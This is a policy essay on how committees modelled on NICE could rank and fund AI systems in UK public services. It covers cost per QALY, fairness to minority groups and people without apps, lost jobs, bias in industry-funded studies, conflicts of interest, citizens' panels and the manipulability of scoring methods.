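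Adding up small benefits is a bigger problem for AI than for most medicines, because software can reach millions of people cheaply. Suppose a chatbot gives a million people 0.0001 QALYs each, equal to about 53 minutes in full health, and another tool saves five lives, worth 20 QALYs each. Both produce 100 QALYs, but Oregon's commissioners would surely have ranked the life-saving tool higher. A government could sort deployments by the seriousness of the problem before comparing costs, as they did.

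### Software that works less well for some people

Software can perform well on average but poorly for a minority. Suppose 1,000 people have a fracture, and 100 of them belong to a group that was rare in the software's training data. Staff find 75% of fractures in both groups. The software, working alone, finds 90% in the majority but only 60% in the minority.

Replacing staff with the software would raise the number of fractures found from 750 to 870, but the number found in the minority would fall from 75 to 60. The best option is to use the software for the majority and keep staff reading the minority's X-rays, which would find 885 fractures. This option is both fairer and more effective, so an analyst doesn't need special weights to justify it.

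The gap would be hard to detect in a study of these 1,000 people, because the minority's result would be accurate only to within about ten percentage points, compared with about two for the majority. Researchers would have to recruit extra patients from the minority to make the comparison that the government's evaluation guidance calls for.

### People without the app

People who don't use the NHS App could gain or lose from NHS England's AI triage. If fewer people queue on the phone, as happened at the Sussex practice that tried the tool, patients who still call should get through sooner.

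The app's effect on people who can't use it depends on how many receptionists the practice keeps. Suppose four receptionists answer 200 calls a day, or 50 each, and half the callers switch to the app. If all four stay on the phones, each answers 25. If the practice keeps only one, that person answers 100, and people who can't use the app wait longer than before. Keeping one receptionist saves more money, so that option would probably rank higher unless the analyst counted the harm to callers. A committee could prevent this harm by recommending the app only where the practice keeps enough staff on the phones.

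### Places that are already well equipped

Hill and colleagues warned that smaller hospitals with older computers may struggle to afford AI. A ranking could make this worse by directing each tool to the hospitals where it is cheapest to install.

Suppose an AI tool costs £50,000 a year and gains 10 QALYs a year in a modern hospital. In a poorly equipped hospital it would gain 25, because patients there wait longer for specialists, but the hospital would also need new computers costing £300,000 a year. At £15,000 per QALY, the net gain is 6.7 QALYs a year in the modern hospital and 1.7 in the other, so the modern hospital gets the tool.

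The ranking changes if the same computers can run three such tools. The poorly equipped hospital would then gain 75 QALYs for £450,000, a net gain of 45 QALYs, compared with 20 in the modern hospital. Assessing the tools together, as with any shared infrastructure, would therefore send AI to the poorly equipped hospital without giving poorer areas extra weight.

### Lost jobs

An ordinary health appraisal treats lower staff costs as a saving and leaves out what happens to the staff. This omission matters little for most drugs, but many AI systems are meant to replace work.

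Ledingham and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI could eliminate 34,000 civil service jobs, saving £1.1 billion a year. If everyone in those jobs were unemployed for a year, their loss of life satisfaction would come to about £203 million at Treasury values, excluding the effect of lost income. Some would find work sooner, and the government could avoid many redundancies by not replacing people who leave.

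Counting this harm would seldom change a decision about a system with large, reliable savings, but it could easily change one about a system that barely pays for itself. It also shows how uneven the effects are, because taxpayers share the savings while a few people lose their jobs. Government Transformation reported an official estimate that AI could do 62% of the work of an administrative assistant, the most junior grade in the civil service. A department could set aside part of the savings for retraining and include that amount in the system's cost.

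### People who cannot work

In June 2026, Benger told the Science and Technology Committee he was concerned that, if NICE credited treatments for returning people to work, it might find a medicine cost-effective for people of working age but not for older adults, who have no job to return to.

His warning applies to AI that treats or advises the public. Suppose an AI physiotherapy programme costs £500 per patient and gives each one 0.02 QALYs, worth £300 at £15,000 per QALY. It also gets employed patients back to work five days sooner, which is worth £750. If the NHS counts that benefit, the programme is worth buying for employed patients but not for those who are retired or too ill to work, even though their health improves just as much.

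The NHS could average the benefit over all patients. If half of the patients have jobs, the programme is worth £675 per patient and they all get it. But that only moves the unfairness from patients to conditions, because AI for back pain would still rank above AI for dementia.

The warning applies less when the time saved is staff time. An AI notetaker saves a doctor as much time with a retired patient as with an employed one. But valuing that time at staff pay can still distort a ranking, unless the department turns the saved time into cash savings. If a senior lawyer is paid £60 an hour and a care worker £13, an hour saved for the lawyer counts more than four times as much, even though the care worker might spend the hour with someone who needs help to eat.

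## Who would sit in judgement, and could they resist pressure?

Somebody has to decide whether an hour of a lawyer's time should count for more than an hour of a care worker's, because no formula can settle it. HTA agencies give such decisions to committees. Analysts calculate the ICER, and the committee decides how far to trust it and whether anything else should affect the recommendation.

Committees can also notice what a model leaves out. Benger told the Science and Technology Committee that NICE's committees include people with direct experience of the condition, who describe benefits that don't appear in the research data. Members may take these benefits into account, but this freedom makes a committee easier to pressure than a formula, because a moving story or a determined company can sway it in ways that outsiders can't see.

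### What makes a decision fair?

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed an answer for societies that cannot agree on who should come first. People who lose out may still accept a decision if they accept the way officials reached it. Their framework, "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions, as Charlton (2019) explains in *NICE and Fair?*:

- Publicity: the agency publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
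- Relevance: fair-minded people would agree that those reasons bear on the decision.
- Appeal and revision: people can challenge a decision, and the agency can change it.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure the agency meets the other three conditions.

The main objection is that a fair procedure does not settle which reasons are good. Suppose two committees each have £1 million for AI tutors. One buys a tutor for children with severe learning disabilities because schools serve them worst. The other buys a maths tutor for everyone because pupils will learn more in total. Both committees publish their reasons and hear appeals, and most people would call both reasons relevant, so the four conditions can't show which committee chose better.

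NICE adds a principle about results to its fair procedure. Its committees start from cost-effectiveness and need a good reason to depart from it. A committee judging AI across government would have no such principle until ministers chose a unit of benefit and a threshold. Until then, it could offer people who lost out from its decisions little more than a fair procedure.

Even publicity is hard to achieve. In 1999 NICE let committees consider a treatment's effect on patients' productivity at work, but it gradually tightened the rule and then excluded such effects. Charlton found the exclusion 45 pages into a 95-page manual, presented as a technical requirement although it is a choice about whose benefits count. Few members of the public would find it there. The decision to value saved staff time at full pay could be just as hard to find in a manual for assessing AI.

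### How much do committees decide?

Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2014), in *The influence of cost-effectiveness and other factors on NICE decisions*, tested how well the ICER alone predicts NICE's decisions. They divided 229 appraisals published up to the end of 2011 into separate decisions, each about one technology for one group of patients. The ICER alone correctly predicted 82% of these decisions. Most other factors, such as whether the patients were children or had no other treatment, made no statistically significant difference, though the type of disease did.

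| Cost per QALY | Estimated chance that NICE refuses |
|---|---|
| £27,000 | 25% |
| £40,000 | 50% |
| £52,000 | 75% |

NICE's published range at the time ended at £30,000. Either the committees used a higher limit, or they often found other reasons to say yes. Thirteen drug companies paid for the study, and they had an interest in knowing how high a price NICE would accept.

The 82% probably overstates the formula's influence. When an agency approves most products, a forecaster who always guesses "yes" will also be right most of the time. More importantly, the committee helps to determine the ICER. *Establishing a reasonable price for an orphan drug* notes that NICE's appraisals often contain several ICERs, and gives priority to the one the committee had clearly adopted. In the invented appraisal of a £6,000 medicine, the committee raised the ICER from £24,000 to £30,000 by deciding that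 the trial was too optimistic. A statistician who saw only the final figure would attribute the committee's judgement to the formula.

For AI, how committees react to weak evidence matters more, because most products have little other evidence. The record on cancer drugs is mixed. *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?* examined 29 appraisals published between January 2014 and March 2016. NICE recommended 18 of the drugs, restricted five and refused six. Every appraisal discussed uncertainty, but the decisions did not appear to depend on the amount. A more recent study, *A comparative analysis of health technology assessment decision-making for cancer drugs*, found that drugs with the most reliable trials had about five times the odds of approval of those with the least reliable. That estimate is very imprecise, and the true ratio could plausibly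 be anywhere from 1.2 to 24.

Committees may also have less freedom than they used to. Charlton compared 32 NICE documents from 1999 to 2018 and interviewed eight people who had worked with NICE or watched it closely. The first manual had eight pages of substance. By 2018 there were two manuals totalling 139 pages. One interviewee thought appraisal was becoming a rubber stamp. Detailed rules help committees treat similar products consistently, but can also force them to overlook differences between products. Under one rule for patients near the end of life, a drug that added three months qualified on the same terms as one that added five years.

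### The council and the protesters

In 2002 NICE acknowledged that it had "no particular legitimacy" to decide the values of the people the NHS serves. It therefore set up a Citizens Council, a representative sample of the public that usually met once or twice a year to discuss moral questions rather than judge individual drugs. The council helped NICE write a set of 13 principles, published in 2005, which committees could depart from for good reason. NICE last revised the principles in 2008, and when Charlton wrote, the council had not met since 2015. NICE has since run one-off exercises, such as its 2023 workshops on how to choose topics.

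Public protest changed NICE's rules more directly. In 2008 NICE refused several drugs for late-stage cancer, and patients and politicians objected. The following year it introduced the end-of-life rule, which in effect raised the limit to £50,000 per QALY for drugs that extended the lives of people with less than two years to live. Charlton reports that NICE never gave any theoretical or empirical basis for the criteria, and that surveys and the council's own discussions suggest the public might not have supported them. (NICE has since replaced the rule with its weights for severity.)

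The lower discount rate for some treatments has a similar history. A committee provisionally rejected a drug for osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that affects children, partly because discounting reduced the value of the decades of life they could gain. After public criticism, NICE allowed a rate of 1.5% in such cases. Several months later it consulted the Citizens Council, which gave qualified support.

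The osteosarcoma protesters had a good point, and without them people might have kept treating the discount rate as a technical detail. But protest favours patients who have a charity, a company or a newspaper behind them. People on a waiting list that grows a little longer don't know which decision to protest against. With AI the imbalance could be worse, because a supplier whose product is refused knows what it has lost, while a family wrongly denied a benefit may not know that software was involved.

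### A fund for what NICE refused

Ministers can also leave a committee's rejection in place and pay for the product anyway. In 2011 the government set up the Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for drugs that NICE had refused or not yet appraised. The fund cost £280 million in 2014/15. The University of York's *Estimating the NICE cost effectiveness threshold* (2015) estimated that other patients lost 21,645 QALYs as a result.

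That figure is £280 million divided by £12,936, their estimate of what the NHS pays for a QALY, so it leaves out what the cancer patients gained. If the fund's drugs cost £50,000 per QALY, those patients gained 5,600 QALYs and the net loss was about 16,000. For the fund to break even at that estimate, its drugs would have had to be better value than almost anything NICE approves. A higher estimate of the cost of an NHS QALY would shrink the loss, but many of these drugs had already failed a test with a limit of £30,000 per QALY.

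The government reformed the fund in 2016. A committee can now recommend a drug for it if the drug could plausibly meet NICE's usual criteria once better data arrive. This brought NICE back into the decision, but it also meant a weaker standard of evidence for cancer than for other diseases.

This has already happened on a smaller scale with AI, when ministers promised chest X-ray software to every NHS trust while NICE's advice still limited it to research and evaluation. NICE's committee can reject the software in a full appraisal, but that would mean contradicting a public promise and asking hospitals to remove something they had just installed.

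Benger told the Lords that NICE's independence in decisions on individual products also protects ministers, since they can honestly tell lobbyists that the decision isn't theirs. The arrangement is worth copying, but ministers who can't change a verdict can still raise the threshold, as they did in the medicines deal with the United States, or create a fund that isn't bound by it. A government could at least require ministers who bypass an AI committee to publish an estimate of what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. A university produced that estimate for the Cancer Drugs Fund, but only after the government had spent the money.

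### Who paid for the study?

Suppliers can influence a committee through the evidence it reads. *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) compared company-funded studies with others in an international registry. The registry held 8,192 cost-effectiveness analyses, and companies had sponsored about 30% of them, according to *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*. Of the company-funded analyses, 78.7% estimated that the product cost less than $50,000 per QALY, compared with 65.4% of the rest.

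Among the 5,877 analyses in which a product cost more and improved health, Xie and Zhou found that ICERs were 33% lower when a company funded the analysis (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). A gap of that size could easily change a decision. If independent researchers estimated that a product cost £36,000 per QALY, just above NICE's current range, a figure 33% lower would be about £24,000, just below it.

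Part of the gap may arise because companies have more reason to pay for studies of products they already expect to do well. That would not explain the results for statins, which lower cholesterol. In the studies covered by *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, every company-funded analysis found its sponsor's statin good value against the alternatives, including rival statins. Two competing drugs cannot each be better value than the other. Independent funding does not guarantee neutrality either, since a university team may have a theory to defend or want another grant.

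NICE has come to rely more on companies for evidence about medicines. Until 2006, independent academics reviewed all the research on a drug themselves, which took 51 weeks. NICE then introduced a 43-week process in which the academics mainly check the company's submission. One of Charlton's interviewees called this change "the start of a slippery slope". In 2017 NICE added a 32-week process for drugs that looked like very good value.

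The temptation will be stronger with AI. Saving 19 weeks matters little for a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades, but it is 18% of the life of a product that lasts two years. NICE's programme for devices and software still has an outside group do the assessments, which is an advantage, but that group has to rely mostly on studies that suppliers ran or helped to run. AI suppliers can also respond to a bad result by saying it applies to an old version, as Rayvolve's maker did, and only a new study can show whether they are right.

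One remedy is for the agency to charge suppliers a fee and choose the researchers itself. Suppliers would still pay for the research, but they could not pick a friendly team or decide whether to publish the results.

### Experts without ties

Benger said NICE spends a lot of time making sure its committee members have no significant conflicts of interest. This may be harder in AI, where many of the people who understand the newest systems work or used to work for the companies that sell them, or depend on those companies for research money and computing time.

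The National Commission that advised on regulating medical AI shows the difficulty. When it began, *MHRA establishes commission to advance AI deployment across the NHS* (Law, 2025) reported that it would include experts from Microsoft and Google. The MHRA lists 12 members, most of them doctors, academics and heads of health organisations. One holds a Cambridge professorship named after DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and is chief scientist at an AI company. This doesn't suggest that anyone gave biased advice, and a commission without such people might have recommended rules that don't work. But advising on general rules is different from deciding whether the NHS should buy a particular company's product.

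A purchasing committee can judge an AI system without much inside knowledge of the industry. The doctors and economists who judge a cancer drug need to know whether the trial was sound and what happened to the patients, not how to make the drug. Similarly, a committee on AI triage mostly needs people who understand trials, emergency care and what happens to callers who get the wrong advice. Engineers from the industry can give evidence and answer questions, as drug companies do now, and then leave before the members decide.

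Conflicts of interest can affect institutions as well as people. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026) came with a mission to help patients benefit from safe AI, support the government's ambition for the most AI-enabled health system in the world, and attract investment. A regulator can reasonably pursue all three, because clear rules may help both patients and companies. An appraisal committee could not, because it must be able to conclude that a hospital should hire two nurses instead of deploying an AI system. The department that promotes AI should therefore not appoint the committee's members, set its budget or decide which of its findings to publish.

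NICE is itself a customer for AI, and its plans for 2026/27 include giving all staff access to generative AI tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, worked with NICE on *Care and consideration* (2026). The study examines the conditions under which NICE could adopt, evaluate and govern AI ethically, mainly for internal processes, according to a summary by the TRFT Library and Knowledge Service. NICE's own use of AI could also affect its independence. If its analysts came to depend on one company's model to review evidence, and that company then submitted a product built on the same model, NICE would be judging its own supplier. Two simple precautions would be to declare such contracts and to use a different model for that appraisal.

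### "NICE is not a governance body"

In June 2026 Lord Ranger of Northwood asked Benger whether NICE wanted to host a central unit on AI governance. The Royal College of Pathologists had suggested NICE as the natural place for the unit, whose work would include agreed rules for testing AI in real clinical settings.

Benger declined, saying that "NICE is not a governance body" but a science-based one that makes recommendations about clinical and cost-effectiveness. He thought governance belonged with the MHRA, which deals with safety, and with the organisations that buy and provide care. He also pointed to the National Commission, which had not yet reported.

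He was right to refuse part of the job, because if NICE supervised AI products after recommending them, it would have a reason to overlook failures that made its recommendations look bad. But agreeing rules for testing AI in hospitals is close to what NICE already does when it tells companies what evidence to collect. The MHRA can establish that a triage tool is safe enough to use, and a hospital can check that its staff use it properly. Neither has much reason to find out whether the tool does more good than the receptionists it replaces.

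Later in the same session, Benger named fragmentation as one of the two problems he most wanted the committee to address. He sympathised with peers who kept hearing witnesses say a problem was somebody else's. His own answer on AI governance also treated the issue as another body's responsibility. The problem is worse outside health, because courts, schools and benefit offices have no equivalent of NICE or the MHRA to refer the question to.

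Whoever got the job would also need to have their work checked. A report from the Ada Lovelace Institute found that the government still lacks ways to measure whether its oversight of AI is working (described in Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). Policymakers have put more effort into writing principles and frameworks than into checking their effects. An AI committee could make its work easier to check by attaching a forecast to each recommendation, such as "this tool will cut missed fractures by 3 per 100", and publishing what happened two years later.

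### What citizens' panels have asked for

In March and April 2026, the polling company Ipsos ran workshops for the Health Foundation on how the government should regulate AI in health care. The discussions, held partly online and partly in person, involved 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff who broadly reflected the UK population. Ipsos reports the results in *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, and the Health Foundation's *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) combines them with a nationally representative poll.

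Participants cared most about accuracy. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time in a real setting. They wanted people to oversee AI, especially in diagnosis, and regulators to keep monitoring it and step in when something went wrong. They valued shorter waits, but only once accuracy and oversight were assured. They would accept lighter rules for administrative tools.

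The workshop participants' standard is stricter than NICE's cost-effectiveness calculation, because a chatbot slightly worse than a nurse would fail it however much money it saved for other patients. But the workshops were about regulation, not how to spend a budget, so they don't show that the public rejects opportunity cost. A panel that had to choose between an excellent tool for one town and a fairly good one for ten might accept less accuracy. An agency that wants to use its citizens' views in a ranking has to ask them to make that kind of choice.

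The National Commission, whose members include the Health Foundation's chief executive, reached similar conclusions. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026), the commission found that the public broadly supports AI that improves health care, but only with strong safety standards, human oversight and openness about when staff use it.

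Nesta, a British innovation charity, ran an advisory process that asked the public about a single product, an AI tool for social workers called Magic Notes. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low survey warns* (Think Digital Partners, 2025) reports that Nesta then recommended procedures for consent, a way for staff to give feedback, and monitoring of waiting times, users' experience and social workers' job satisfaction. The supplier welcomed the exercise because it showed what earns public confidence. The advice looks sensible, but the organisers described the process as a way to build trust in AI, which is not quite the same as asking people whether the public should pay for it. Participants need to know that they can reject the product.

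Over four online workshops for the NHS AI Lab, 47 people compared three ways to decide on access to health data for AI research: somebody decides on people's behalf, a group decides together, or each person decides alone. Participants often suggested a combination, according to Ipsos' *Understanding how the public feel decisions should be made*. A similar combination would suit a ranking of AI systems. A standing citizens' council could advise on general questions, such as how much extra weight to give to health gains for poorer people, and an expert committee could apply the answers to each product. NICE had roughly this arrangement until it stopped convening its citizens' council.

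### Secret prices, secret models

The ICERs in NICE's appraisals include confidential discounts, so an outsider who knows only the list price can't reproduce them. The NHS benefits from this confidentiality because companies offer bigger discounts when other buyers can't see them, but the public loses part of the explanation for NICE's decisions. An agency could restore some of it by publishing the highest price at which it would recommend a product. If an AI tool adds 0.001 QALYs per patient and has no other effect on costs, it is worth up to £25 per patient at a threshold of £25,000 per QALY. Publishing that figure would let anyone check the reasoning without revealing the price the NHS pays.

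Secrecy about the system itself is harder to work around. A supplier may refuse to disclose its training data, its standing instructions or even which company's model it uses. A committee can still judge the product by its results, just as doctors used some medicines long before anyone knew how they worked. But without those details, it can't tell whether an update has changed the product, or whether two rival tools share a model and could fail together. The committee should see the details in confidence and refuse to appraise products whose suppliers won't provide them.

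Agencies have good reason to keep some test material secret. If an agency published the X-rays it uses to test software that detects fractures, for example, suppliers could train their products on them and the next test would be worthless. The agency can still publish how it chose the X-rays and how each product scored, including for different groups of patients.

Confidentiality should count for less when a system makes decisions about individuals. If software misses a patient's fracture, the patient can get another X-ray, but someone who loses a benefit has to contest the reason for the decision, and can't if that reason is a trade secret.

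The formal appeals that Benger described apply only to technology appraisals, and most AI products go through a different programme. In any appeals system, suppliers have a strong reason to challenge refusals, but hardly anyone has a reason to challenge approvals. If only refusals are challenged, a nervous committee will learn to approve. A government could correct this by letting groups such as claimants' advisers, patients' charities and staff unions appeal against approvals, and by paying their costs when they have an arguable case.

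### Committee or scorecard?

Multi-criteria decision analysis adds up weighted scores, and the people who fill in the spreadsheet can still choose the winner. The method seems to avoid much of this trouble because anyone can read the weights and lobbyists cannot influence the arithmetic.

In the earlier invented example, an AI tutor scored 80 for benefit and 40 for evidence, and a tool for correcting benefit payments scored 50 and 80. If benefit has 55% of the weight, the payment tool wins by 63.5 to 62. At 60%, the tutor wins by 64 to 62. Both weights look reasonable, so an official who had already seen the scores could choose the weight that favours either system and defend it. A small change to a score can also change the winner. With the weight at 55%, the tutor would win if its supplier persuaded officials to raise its evidence score from 40 to 45.

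Officials can prevent anyone from adjusting the weights to favour a particular bid by fixing them before any bids arrive. They can make the scores harder to manipulate by defining each one in advance (for example, 80 for a randomised trial in the intended setting and 40 for a study of past cases) and having two teams score separately. These rules cost almost nothing, and a scoring exercise without them is probably easier to manipulate than a committee. A lobbyist has to convince most of a committee's members, some of them in public, and the members can ask about matters that nobody thought to include as a criterion.

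Committees are less open about how much each reason counted. NICE might say that it considered innovation, uncertainty and the severity of the disease, but a reader couldn't tell which of them decided the matter. Dakin and colleagues describe their method as a way to uncover these hidden weights, which they compare to the explicit weights in a scoring exercise. They used more than a decade of NICE's decisions, and most of the factors they tested still had no clear effect.

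A new AI committee would have no such record for years, so it should show more of its reasoning from the start. It could score every product by rules published in advance, discuss the resulting ranking, and change it whenever members thought it was wrong, as long as they recorded which products they moved and why. If Oregon's commissioners had been required to give a reason for each treatment they moved by hand, outsiders could have tested their judgement too.
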